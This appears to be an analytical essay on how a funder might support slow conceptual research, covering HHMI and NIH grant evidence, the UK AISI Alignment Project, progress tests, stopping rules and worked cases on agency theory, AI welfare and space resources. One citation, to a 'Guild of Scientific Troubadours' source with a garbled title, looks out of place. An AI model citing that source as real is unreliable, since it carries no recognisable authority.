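AI may be making publication counts a worse guide to progress. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Nature, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI. It scored 0.875 against experts' labels, on a scale where 1 means no missed papers and no false alarms. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

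Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years sooner. But their papers covered a narrower range of subjects. Hao and colleagues mapped papers as points, with similar subjects close together, then measured how far the most distant paper in a batch lay from the batch's centre. The median distance was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to engage with one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. AI use was concentrated in topics with plentiful data and was almost unrelated to which topics funders favoured.

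The 4.63 per cent figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. The study can't fully separate the effect of AI from differences between scientists who adopt it and those who don't, though adopters' advantage in papers and citations remained among scientists with similar early careers. Most of the data predate today's language models.

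*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) associates AI use with more novelty and more citations, depending on how researchers use the AI. This result can hold alongside the finding it seems to contradict, because many papers can each combine ideas in a new way and still cover the same few topics.

Neither result is much evidence about philosophy, and Hao and colleagues left out mathematics, where AI now does well without large data sets. AI may draw mathematicians towards problems that a computer can check. The theorist would lose out either way, because a colleague who moved to a topic better suited to AI might soon have three times as many publications as she does without being a better researcher. The funder can protect her by using the earlier calculation of portfolio shares to fix the share of posts for slow work in advance, and by comparing her only with other people who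 do such work.

### What longer grants achieve

The best-known evidence on long grants comes from American biomedicine. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, with scientists on standard grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI appointed people for five years, usually renewed them at least once, and let them change direction. It gave those it dropped two more years of funding while they looked for other support. The standard NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a defined project, and was hard to renew after a failure.

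Azoulay and colleagues followed the work of 73 scientists, whom HHMI appointed from 1993 to 1995, through 2006, according to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *make better science less limits longer time* (2009). The comparison group was NIH-funded scientists in the same subfields who had won prestigious early-career prizes. Azoulay and colleagues weighted this group to resemble the HHMI scientists before their appointment, then compared how the two groups' output changed.

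Support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) raised the number of papers scientists published by 39 per cent, and the number among the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. HHMI scientists also published 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. If HHMI had merely picked rising stars, we would expect fewer of these papers, so the increase is some of the best evidence that its support led people to take more risks.

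Still, HHMI didn't assign places at random, so it may have chosen scientists for promise that the weighting missed. Its scientists also got prestige, detailed feedback and contact with one another, so the study supports the whole package but can't show how much the extra years contributed.

Later evidence suggests that extra years may do little by themselves. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered a nationally representative sample of academic researchers hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms. Longer grants made only tenured researchers more willing to take risks. Both longer and larger grants made researchers less concerned with speed, but a summary from the Innovation Growth Lab describes all these effects as small. Researchers also valued extra money far more than extra time. People may behave differently with a real grant, as Nature noted in reporting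 the survey. HHMI extended its terms from five years to seven in 2017.

The NIH has also tried more flexible grants. According to the Good Science Project, unpublished figures from 2022 showed that scientists who held these grants were slightly more productive and slightly more cited. The project argues that the grants should instead be judged by whether unusual discoveries become more common after twenty years.

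Gaps between grants seem to cause harm. Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* describes a study of laboratories whose NIH money was interrupted. In laboratories with a single grant, staff left universities and their relative earnings fell by 20 per cent. Laboratories with several grants showed no such effects. A theorist with one funder is vulnerable in the same way as the single-grant laboratories, so she needs to hear about renewal well before her money runs out.

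Only some of this applies to conceptual research. According to the theory behind the HHMI study, a funder encourages exploration by tolerating early failure, rewarding later success and giving good feedback throughout. In biomedicine, an experiment eventually shows whether a risky idea works. In 1980 NIH reviewers advised Mario Capecchi to drop a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put most of his effort into it anyway, had strong evidence within four years, and later shared a Nobel prize. The reviewers who had misjudged his prospects recognised his results. If readers can't recognise a good theory of agency, a funder who tolerates early failure may end up funding failed work indefinitely.

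The timescale also differs. HHMI could wait a decade to see which scientists did well, but the central guess is that the early period will last about five years. It seems reasonable to give the theorist a shorter first term than HHMI does, while copying its freedom to change direction, its detailed feedback and its gradual phase-out of funding.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) leads a fund that supports theory with a distant payoff. AISI launched the fund in July 2025, and the total had reached £27 million when it announced the first round's results in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Companies, charities and other governments contribute. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, partly to support work that would still matter if today's main methods stopped scaling, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment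 research fund*.

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* asks for work on stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, or on designing systems that don't attempt them. One of the funded projects applies the economics of incentives and information to AI, including how to design what a system remembers and forgets. A theory of agency could fit these aims if the theorist linked it to them, but research on the moral status of digital minds probably wouldn't fit.

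UK AISI's Alignment Project offers grants of £50,000 to £1 million. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (UK AISI, 2025) recommends projects of 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months when AISI pays for them directly. More than 800 people or teams applied, and AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen. Proposals had to meet standards for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity. An AISI researcher helped each shortlisted applicant improve the proposal but, to avoid advocacy, had no vote on the panel that assessed it. The rules do not favour theory over experiment, or distant effects over immediate ones.

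The payment terms suit the theorist less well. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears against milestones, and may ask for part of the money back if a project is left unfinished without good reason. Since she expects most of her definitions to fail, she would be wise to propose "test five definitions and report what defeats each" as the milestone, instead of "define agency". Two years is enough for her thirty-page file, but is only a tenth of her programme. She couldn't count on a second grant either. AISI had planned another round for summer 2026, but according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme in 2026 is now unlikely.

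Some of the team that ran the fund have since left to start Resolution, an alignment theory non-profit. Its grant is much larger, at $108 million plus another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The grant decision took six weeks. Resolution lists agent foundations among its interests, but it expects superintelligence perhaps within a few years and wants theory that moves fast with AI's help. Theory now has substantial funding, but little of it seems meant for researchers whose work needs twenty years.

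### Judging progress without quick feedback

Whoever funds her, the theorist will need to show progress long before she has a theory. RESI, an institute that tries to make AI safe by design, counts rigorous definitions, descriptions of what is achievable under stated assumptions, and working demonstrations as progress. It also values impossibility proofs, since they may show that researchers need to reformulate the problem. Research on agency is still far from producing most of these, but there are earlier signs of progress.

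A researcher's question should become narrower and clearer over time. She might begin with "What is an agent?" and after a year be asking when a group of agents counts as a single agent. People can also narrow a question by keeping only the easy parts, so the funder should ask what she left out and whether the remaining question still bears on a decision.

She should also have given up some approaches and be able to say why. Her log of failed definitions is the evidence for this, but a long log proves little if the definitions were never plausible. The funder can ask an outsider to read each definition before seeing the objection to it. If the outsider found the definition plausible, rejecting it taught people something. Researchers may still need encouragement to report failures. Resolution asks how to sustain a culture of celebrating negative results in a job advertisement in Astral Codex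 Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

In a stricter test, the funder rather than the theorist picks three outside critics and gives them four pages on her main result. Working separately, each critic writes down what she is claiming and what would count against it, then applies her definition to the test cases she never published. A critic who thinks she is wrong but can state her claim exactly is better evidence of progress than an admirer who can't. If the critics disagree about whether a company is an agent under her definition, the definition isn't finished. Passing the test shows only that the idea is clear, and a clear idea can still be wrong, as the aether theory was.

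Use by outsiders is better evidence but slower to appear. A biologist might use the researcher's distinction to decide which insect colonies to treat as single organisms, or a company might use it to sort its AI systems. Such use matters if they would have done something different without the distinction. Citations are a poor substitute for this evidence. An absence of users means little in the first two years but would be worrying after five.

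The blind trial of the newest AI models, repeated every few months, can also measure her progress if half the runs get her notes and half get only the published literature. If the notes lead to better answers, her groundwork is already helping a successor. If they make no difference, it probably isn't, however impressive the notes look. Both sets of runs must use the same model, or an improvement might come from the model instead. AI's failure doesn't prove that she is doing well. According to Resolution, AI still lacks the best researchers' judgement about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, but she may lack it too.

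The funder shouldn't combine these signs into a score, since the theorist would then have a reason to work for the score.

### When to stop

The theorist and the funder should agree on stopping rules before the first payment. For a two-year grant they might agree to end full-time work if any of these happens:

- After 12 months, she can't state a narrower question than the one in her application or name a serious approach she has rejected.
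- After 18 months, outside critics still restate her main result in incompatible ways, although she has rewritten it once.
- The hardest step has defeated her for a year and she has no different way to attempt it.
- In two trials in a row, AI models do no better with her notes than without them.
- The decision that the work was meant to inform has passed, or has moved too close for her to finish in time.

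A review helps only if weak programmes are more likely to fail it than strong ones. Suppose 20 out of 100 slow programmes would succeed if continued, and that these strong programmes pass the review 80 per cent of the time, while the 80 weak ones pass 40 per cent of the time. Then 16 strong and 32 weak programmes pass, so the share that would succeed rises from a fifth to a third. The review also ends four programmes that would have succeeded. If the critics are easily impressed and pass 70 per cent of the weak programmes, the share rises only to 22 per cent, which hardly justifies holding the review. The funder could use the planted-error test for readers to find out how easily its critics are impressed.

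Under the rules above, a programme needs intermediate products such as techniques or data, but reviewers need not expect it to succeed. This partly answers the objection that such rules would have ended some of the best slow research. Balaban's work on the Yang–Mills problem went unfinished for decades, but he had techniques that other mathematicians could examine. Capecchi had strong data within four years, although his reviewers had unanimously disliked his plan. The rules would still end a programme whose author worked in silence for seven years and then produced a masterpiece. A funder with many posts could keep one without reviews for such a person, but it should expect to lose the money.

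Stopping rules can also make people cautious. In the theory behind the HHMI study, a funder gets more exploration if it can promise not to end a grant after poor early results, even when ending it at that point would be efficient. HHMI scientists found their first review lax and focused mainly on whether they had taken on uncertain new work. The second depended much more on performance. At the theorist's 12-month review, reviewers could likewise check only whether she has tried difficult things and recorded what happened.

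The clearest sign of failure is when a researcher gives a reason for continuing that no result could overturn. "The subject is too important to abandon" and "foundations take time" would be true whatever she found, so they are no evidence of whether her year went well. "The critics haven't understood it" may be a fair reply once, but if she still has to say it after rewriting the result, it becomes a reason to stop. The funder can ask her at the start to describe a finding that would make her give up, and should worry before paying if she can't think of one.

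Other warning signs are easier to miss. The researcher may add an exception to her definition for every counterexample, or introduce new terms faster than she settles cases with them. Her own students may be the only people using her ideas. The officer who championed the grant is badly placed to notice these signs and should have no vote on renewal. AISI similarly keeps its research sponsors off the assessment panel.

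If a funder stops a project, the researcher's salary shouldn't end the same week. Six more months of pay would give her time to write up the failures and find other work. If the renewal decision comes at month 18 of a two-year grant, the budget already covers those six months.

### Choosing the people

The funder also has to ask how well each candidate would do this work and what they would do otherwise. Suppose one candidate would produce 10 units of value a year on agency and 8 in her present job on AI security. Another would produce 6 on agency, but only 1 in his present job. Hiring the first would add 2 units a year and hiring the second would add 5, so the second is the better appointment even though he is the weaker theorist. If someone equally good would replace the first candidate in her security job, hiring her would add nearly 10 units, and she would be the better appointment.

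By the same reasoning, funding a tenured philosopher who already studies agency may add little, even if that person is the best in the field, because the grant may pay for work that would happen anyway. Paying for relief from teaching might give such a person an extra day or two a week for research, for much less than a full salary. If the survey by Myers and Tham is right, a long grant is also more likely to encourage risk-taking in researchers who have tenure. A younger theorist may avoid risks however long the grant lasts, because she will need publications to get her next job. Promising to pay her after the grant ends would help a little.

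Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used NIH data to show that getting scientists to move even to slightly different topics takes a substantial amount of money. More productive scientists seem to pursue grants targeted at specific topics, and their productivity may more than offset the extra cost. A funder with one post to fill would probably still do better to look for someone who already works on agency in their spare time.

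Candidates whose work is unfinished are hard to compare on their records, so the interview matters. The funder can ask a candidate to describe an idea she held for years and then abandoned, and what changed her mind. It can also send her a strong objection to her current definition a week before the interview and see how she responds. Someone who defends every detail is a riskier choice, because she will work for years without experiments to show her where she is wrong.

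Small trial grants are useful for people with no track record. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* describes a $250,000 grant in 2019 to some students' side project, which grew into MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that the funder now counts among its most important grantees. Funders tend to remember the small grants that worked, so the example is weak evidence of how often such grants succeed. But three months' pay costs far less than a two-year post, and a candidate could use the time to attempt one definition and have critics look for flaws in it. If no applicant would be much better at working on agency than at their current work, the funder should give the post to a short project and advertise again next year.

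## Three research programmes taken through the steps

The funder has two candidates for slow research so far, the theory of agency and the moral status of AI systems. The allocation of resources in space is a useful third, because the stakes are enormous but the thinking may be relatively easy.

A dagger (†) marks illustrative numbers, and any result that depends on one is also illustrative. Let *r* be the value of a year of the slow work divided by the value of a year on the best short project, before any discount for timing. The score is *r* multiplied by the share of the slow year's value that remains after that discount. If the score is above 1, the slow work is worth more than the short project.

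In *Which questions can't we punt?*, Vaintrob and colleagues go through seven areas of AI strategy and don't rule any of them out completely. On aligning superintelligent AI, for instance, they would postpone plans that put such a system into a world much like today's, but keep working on better concepts for alignment and on building systems safe enough to trust with later problems. They think it may be important to guard against coups that could happen soon, but see little case for working directly on coups that only much stronger AI would make possible. So the funder has to split each programme into parts before it can decide anything.

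### The theory of agency

The theorist wants to know what an agent is, when a group of agents counts as a single agent, and how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice. The work is slow because she can't see what the next definition needs until the current one fails.

AI is already strong at the part that can be proved. Willison (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with no progress on its main result for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000, though OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

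AI's performance in decision theory is more mixed. The best model gets 98 per cent of the benchmark's questions with correct answers right, while guessing would get 40 per cent, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Another 130 questions are about attitudes and have no objectively correct answers. Some concern Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a fortune in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave a smaller, visible prize behind. A model can work out what each theory of choice recommends, but decision theorists want to know which theory is right.

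Models are also weaker at judging arguments. Cooper and colleagues found that the best models were still well below the practical ceiling in August 2026.

To set the need date, the theorist has to name a decision that her answer would change. A plausible one is how far people should let AI systems design and manage one another. Suppose people need her answer in year 8†, and AI speeds up her work from year 5†. If she starts now and gets her two years† of unavoidable waiting done first, she will have fifteen of her eighteen years† of thought left in year 5. To fit those into the three years before the need date, she needs at least a fivefold speed-up.

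A smaller question fits more easily into the time available. Suppose she spends two years† working out when a group of AI agents counts as one agent, and wants the results by year 5† so that AI systems can build on them. She could start as late as year 3. But waiting that long would be risky, because the early period might end as soon as August 2027, before she could finish even if she started tomorrow.

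The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, has already faced a decision like this one. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an idealised agent should reason and choose. In 2017 it turned to more engineering-heavy research, but by the end of 2020 Soares wrote that this work had largely failed. At the start of 2024, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research in a strategy update (MIRI, 2024).

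That June, MIRI announced that it was parting ways with its Agent Foundations team. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, increasingly doubted that such work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes". The leadership had considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both.

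The stated reason was time, and MIRI praised the team's work. That reason fits the institute's own forecasts. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast put artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people in all areas) nine years away. Suppose a theory of agency needs one of Soares's 25-year chains†, and AI can speed up the research only in the last two years† before then. People would do seven years of the work first, and AI would have to make the remaining 18 years of work go nine times faster. On the mean forecast, 14.6 years, AI would still have to make the remaining work go about six times faster.

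MIRI's alternative had also improved. The strategy update describes the public and policymakers as more receptive to warnings about extinction than the institute had expected. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking attendees how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. This receptiveness gave MIRI a better use for its staff than it had in 2013, regardless of its view of the theory.

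One MIRI staff member disagreed, writing in the same update that research was the institute's greater advantage in the medium to long term and that its experience with agent foundations could help produce theory for safety standards.

Outsiders objected too. One commenter on the June announcement had drafted an open letter against the decision, arguing that the field should be ready in case there is a period when AI can help with the research. This is close to Nesov's argument for groundwork. After talking to the team, the commenter concluded that the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work. Another commenter asked why anyone who campaigns for a pause in AI development would drop research that the pause is supposed to make time for. The reply from MIRI's side was that its leaders didn't have enough hope in this research to keep supporting it.

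MIRI has continued in the same direction since. In December 2024, MIRI (2024) said that alignment research, at MIRI and across the field, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. It now campaigns for a halt to the development of increasingly general AI, and on its *Research* page it describes alignment research as a fairly small part of its activities. Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) mentions six new papers from its governance team.

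The research continued elsewhere. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* describes a five-day conference for about 35 people in March 2026, the third in its series, on subjects such as decision theory, abstraction and causality. Iliad also organises a larger annual meeting on mathematical alignment, for more than a hundred people. With Resolution's grant as well, the field probably has more money than it did when MIRI left.

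Letting a team go uses up research time, which a budget doesn't show. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for over a month. The decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and looking for work and grants took up more of it later.

The theorist's funder can learn more from someone who joined the field. In *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* (2026), Duleba describes leaving MIRI, where she had managed communications, to work full time with John Wentworth on natural abstractions (roughly, the concepts any capable mind would find useful). She says a few hours of his explanations give her about a week of material, and he has never properly written down much of what he knows. If other theorists are like him, a good part of the field's progress isn't available to any AI system that might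 continue it.

So MIRI's reasoning counts heavily against paying for the whole theory, but much less against paying for a two-year piece that leaves behind definitions, failures and test cases. The earlier figures for a definition were a *q* of 40 per cent† and a *g* (the share of value that survives when AI takes over) of 0.3†. If the theorist attempts the whole theory and can't finish it without AI, her year of work keeps 0.12 of its value, and *r* would have to be more than 8.

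She can finish the smaller question herself. Suppose her answer comes too late in a quarter† of the cases where AI doesn't take over. Her year then keeps

0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.57

of its value. If *r* is 2†, the score is 1.14, and the funder should hire her for two years.

The margin is small: the decision reverses if *r* falls below 1.75, if *q* rises above 56 per cent, or if *g* is below about 0.13. If AI were as likely to become good enough at definitions as at theorems, *q* would be 55 per cent, just short of reversing the decision. The funder should therefore run the blind trial on one of her solved problems before it signs anything, and again during the grant.

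It should also steer her towards real systems. In a footnote, Vaintrob and colleagues suggest that grander or more idealised questions tend to crowd out timely ones, such as how to model imperfect agents. The groups of AI agents that a regulator will have to classify in year 3 won't be perfect, even though a theory of perfect agents may be easier to formalise.

### The moral status and treatment of AI systems

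The second programme asks whether AI systems have interests that matter for their own sake, and how people should treat them while nobody knows. The first question is slow to answer because the science of consciousness hasn't settled what would count as evidence. In April 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic begins research into whether advanced AI could have experiences* reported on a discussion at Anthropic about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its model at the time. Participants' estimates of the chance that it was conscious ranged from 0.15 to 15 per cent. When colleagues' estimates for the same model differ by a factor of a hundred, more data on it probably won't resolve their disagreement.

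AI models have the same limited skill at judging arguments about consciousness as they have at other philosophy. Their reports about their own experience are also poor evidence, because developers train them to answer in particular ways.

A theory of moral status can't be ready in time for the decision in the earlier example, where a legislature votes in 2034 and needs the answer by 2031, about year 5†. If the theory takes twenty serial years† of work and AI makes that work five times faster from year 4†, researchers would have had to start eleven years ago. Legislators will have to choose a rule without the theory.

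That leaves the treatment of AI systems, where the best-known disagreement about timing lies. Vaintrob and colleagues would postpone asking what kind of software around a model is good for its welfare, or exactly how companies should respond to different kinds of self-report. They assume that large numbers of digital beings with moral status won't appear in the very near term. They do think it useful to study provisional and preventative measures, which decisions might be hard to reverse, what the public is likely to end up believing, and what sort of thing the possible moral patient even is. (It could be the model, one conversation with it, or the character it plays.)

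The grantmaker who replied to them agreed that the detailed questions can easily wait, but thought other work on AI welfare was much more worth doing now. The best reason, in the grantmaker's view, was to avoid locking in bad norms or, more ambitiously, to set good ones that are easy to follow. The grantmaker was also convinced that, because AI welfare is about to attract attention for misleading reasons, discussion of it will be saner if sensible people are already involved.

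The commenter expected to disagree with Vaintrob and colleagues, but their lists overlap a good deal, and both include precautions that take few resources. The main difference is that Vaintrob and colleagues assume a question about AI welfare should wait until somebody gives a reason why it can't, while the commenter thinks the danger of bad norms is already a reason not to delay a whole class of work.

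Since that exchange in early 2026, companies have settled some of these questions without waiting for either side. Anthropic has gone furthest. Flora (2026), in *Cos'è il "benessere dei modelli" e perché Anthropic vieta di maltrattare Claude*, gives the sequence:

- In April 2025 the company began a research programme on model welfare.
- In August 2025 it let Claude end abusive conversations.
- In November 2025 it promised to keep the weights of retired models (the numbers that make up a model) and to interview each model before retirement.
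- In January 2026 it gave Claude's welfare a section of the constitution that it trains Claude on.
- From 12 November 2026 it has banned sustained and needless cruelty towards its models.

The ban is narrow, exempting ordinary frustration, dark fiction and testing, and a user whose conversation Claude has ended can start another immediately. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic bans sustained abuse of Claude AI models* reports that Anthropic remains "highly uncertain" whether its models have moral status. *Digital Minds in 2025* adds that Anthropic brought in an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to assess a model's welfare, and made internal commitments about keeping its promises to models.

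Other companies have adopted much less. Google DeepMind advertised a research post covering machine consciousness in 2025, and Google researchers organised a conference on the subject. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, called research on model welfare premature and dangerous in 2025, according to Observer's *Anthropic Is Hiring Researchers to Study A.I. Consciousness and Welfare* (2025). In September 2026 he wrote that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer" and that giving them rights would be a recipe for disaster, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic bans ‘cruel’ behaviour against its Claude AI*.

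Companies therefore already face one of the questions that the post would postpone, which is how to respond to self-reports. According to *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle*, a model that Anthropic interviewed recommended, among other things, helping users cope with losing a model they had grown attached to, and the company acted on its suggestions. The essay compares such interviews to a pastry chef asking a croissant whether it is flaky. But companies can take small steps without working out exactly how to treat a self-report. They can rewrite a help page in a day, and keeping a model's weights preserves options. So this part of the post's verdict holds up fairly well.

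The commenter's second argument has held up even better. In 2026, after researchers described what they called a "pain axis" inside AI models, somebody built an "AI torture chamber" that went viral with the models' desperate-sounding pleas (Engadget, *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, 2026). Many people probably first heard of the subject that way.

It is harder to tell whether early research prevents bad norms. Kyle Fish worked on a report arguing that companies should take AI welfare seriously, then joined Anthropic in September 2024, and the company took the first of its measures within a year. But Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher* notes that Anthropic had helped fund early research behind the report. A company already interested in AI welfare might have done much the same anyway, and the report evidently hasn't persuaded Microsoft.

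It is also disputed which norms are bad. As Transformer's article explains, people could create and mistreat vast numbers of beings that matter, or they could give machines resources that humans and animals need far more. Suleyman and Fish would each say that the other's norm is the dangerous one to lock in. A researcher who tries to set norms early could push in the wrong direction, and the funder has to account for that risk.

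Suppose companies will settle their main habits by year 2†, and a useful set of precautions takes one serial year† to work out. Without AI help, the work has to start by year 1. If the four conditions for *q* have probabilities of 30, 90, 60 and 50 per cent†, they multiply to give only an 8 per cent chance that AI takes over the question in time, so the work keeps 92 per cent of its value.

Its value also depends on whether early norms stick. Say there is an even chance† that they do, and that the work is worth only a fifth† as much if they don't, so that on average it is worth 0.6 of the full amount. If *r* is 3† for norms that stick, because so few people work on them, the score is

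0.92 × 0.6 × 3 ≈ 1.65.

The funder should pay for a year of this work unless the chance that early norms stick is below about 20 per cent.

It also reverses if the researcher is too likely to promote the wrong norm. If a wrong norm does as much harm as a right one does good, a 20 per cent chance of error brings the score down to 1. If the researcher recommends only measures that are cheap and easy to undo, so that a mistake does a tenth† of that harm, the chance of error can reach 36 per cent before the score falls that far. Keeping retired models is clearly such a measure, but granting AI systems property rights is not.

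The result is different for the detailed questions. Suppose *q* is 60 per cent† for them, and half† of the work would turn out to concern the wrong kind of system. They would then keep a fifth of their value, so *r* would have to be more than 5. That verdict depends on an assumption flagged in the post. If huge numbers of digital minds were likely within two years, *q* would fall to something like the 8 per cent above, today's systems would be the right ones to study, and an *r* of 1.1 would be enough.

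During the funded year, the researcher should also start the annual survey of what the public believes about AI systems. Paying to improve AI's reasoning is no substitute, because the improvement would come after the companies had formed their habits.

### The allocation of resources in space

The third programme is about who may claim and use what lies beyond Earth, from orbits and lunar ice to other galaxies. People are slow at this mainly because treaties take years to negotiate. Much of the analysis is law, economics and engineering, which AI already does well or is likely to do well soon. What counts as a fair share is a conceptual question, probably about as hard for AI as the theory of agency.

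Vaintrob and colleagues would postpone questions such as how to split up galaxies and enforce the split, because they don't expect anyone to make such deals during the early period. They accept that developing concepts for later thinkers, or building coalitions around some ideas, might be valuable now, and they don't object to some scoping.

MacAskill and Moorhouse, who fear that early norms will persist, are less willing to wait. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they urge people to start early on a legal framework for property claims. Their worry has some historical support. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space but doesn't clearly settle who owns what a company extracts there, and governments still frame their arguments in its terms.

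An early lead in space might limit later choices even without a treaty. In a Forethought podcast from November 2026, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could then lock its rivals out of space. They also described the advantages of arriving first: good orbital slots are scarce, the leader gets more chances to improve its designs, and a country with industry in space can build there with material it doesn't have to launch from Earth.

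A simple calculation shows how such a lead could last. Suppose a country's industry in space doubles every year†, and a rival starts three years later† from the same size and grows just as fast. The leader is then always eight times as large as the rival. If both keep growing until they have taken everything within reach, the leader ends up with eight ninths of it.

But the rival may not tolerate that. Parrack and Davidson also covered jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites, and Parrack expects the United States to build the means to dominate space but refrain from using them. Both think the issue could shape a grand bargain between the United States and China even if no race happens. In that case, at least some questions about space would need answers sooner.

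This is the best reply to the case for waiting, and it mostly concerns nearby space over the next decade. Someone could write a useful paper in a few months on what other countries should ask for while the American lead is incomplete. That work isn't slow, so the funder should let it compete with the other short projects.

The slow part, a theory of how to divide the distant universe, still looks like something to leave. Suppose it takes five serial years†, people need it in year 20†, and AI makes the work five times faster from year 5†. The work could then start as late as year 19. With a *q* of 95 per cent†, even an *r* of 10† gives a score of only 0.5. The decision would reverse if *q* were below 90 per cent or *r* were above 20.

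An early treaty wouldn't strengthen the case for the theory either. If countries agree next year on rules that reach beyond the solar system, a theory that takes five years will be four years late. A short project might finish in time, for instance one to draft a clause that limits an agreement to nearby resources and ends it after twenty years unless the parties renew it.

Its value depends on how likely such an agreement is. Suppose there is a 5 per cent† chance that one of the next few years' agreements would otherwise bind the use of distant resources. If drafting has an *r* of 10† in that case and keeps 90 per cent† of its value, the score is

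0.05 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.45.

The drafting is worthwhile if the chance exceeds about 11 per cent. Few people could say with confidence whether it is 5 or 15 per cent, so the funder should spend two weeks asking space lawyers what negotiators are discussing, and ask again whenever a major power proposes a new agreement.

### The three results

| | Agency | AI welfare | Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer needed | Year 8† | Year 2† for company norms | Year 20† for distant resources |
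| Serial time | 20 years† for the theory, 2† for one question | 1 year† for precautions | 5 years† |
| *q* | 40%† | 8%† | 95%† |
| Worth doing now | One definition, with its failures and test cases | Reversible precautions and a yearly survey | Two weeks of scoping |
| Decision | Fund for two years | Fund for one year | Wait |
| Reverses if | *q* is above 56% | Early norms have less than a 20% chance of sticking | *q* is below 90% |

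The results differ even though all three programmes have far-off payoffs and space may have the largest. AI welfare gets a post because companies are already forming habits that could outlast the uncertainty about it, and a year's work can still influence them. Agency gets one because otherwise there may be no usable definition by the time people need one, and because even failed attempts could help an AI system that later takes over the work. The distant part of space doesn't get one because hardly anyone can act on the answer soon, and by the time they can, they will probably have had years of help from AI that is good at most of the work. Even if a treaty threatened to settle the matter early, the funder would need a lawyer for six months rather than the theory.
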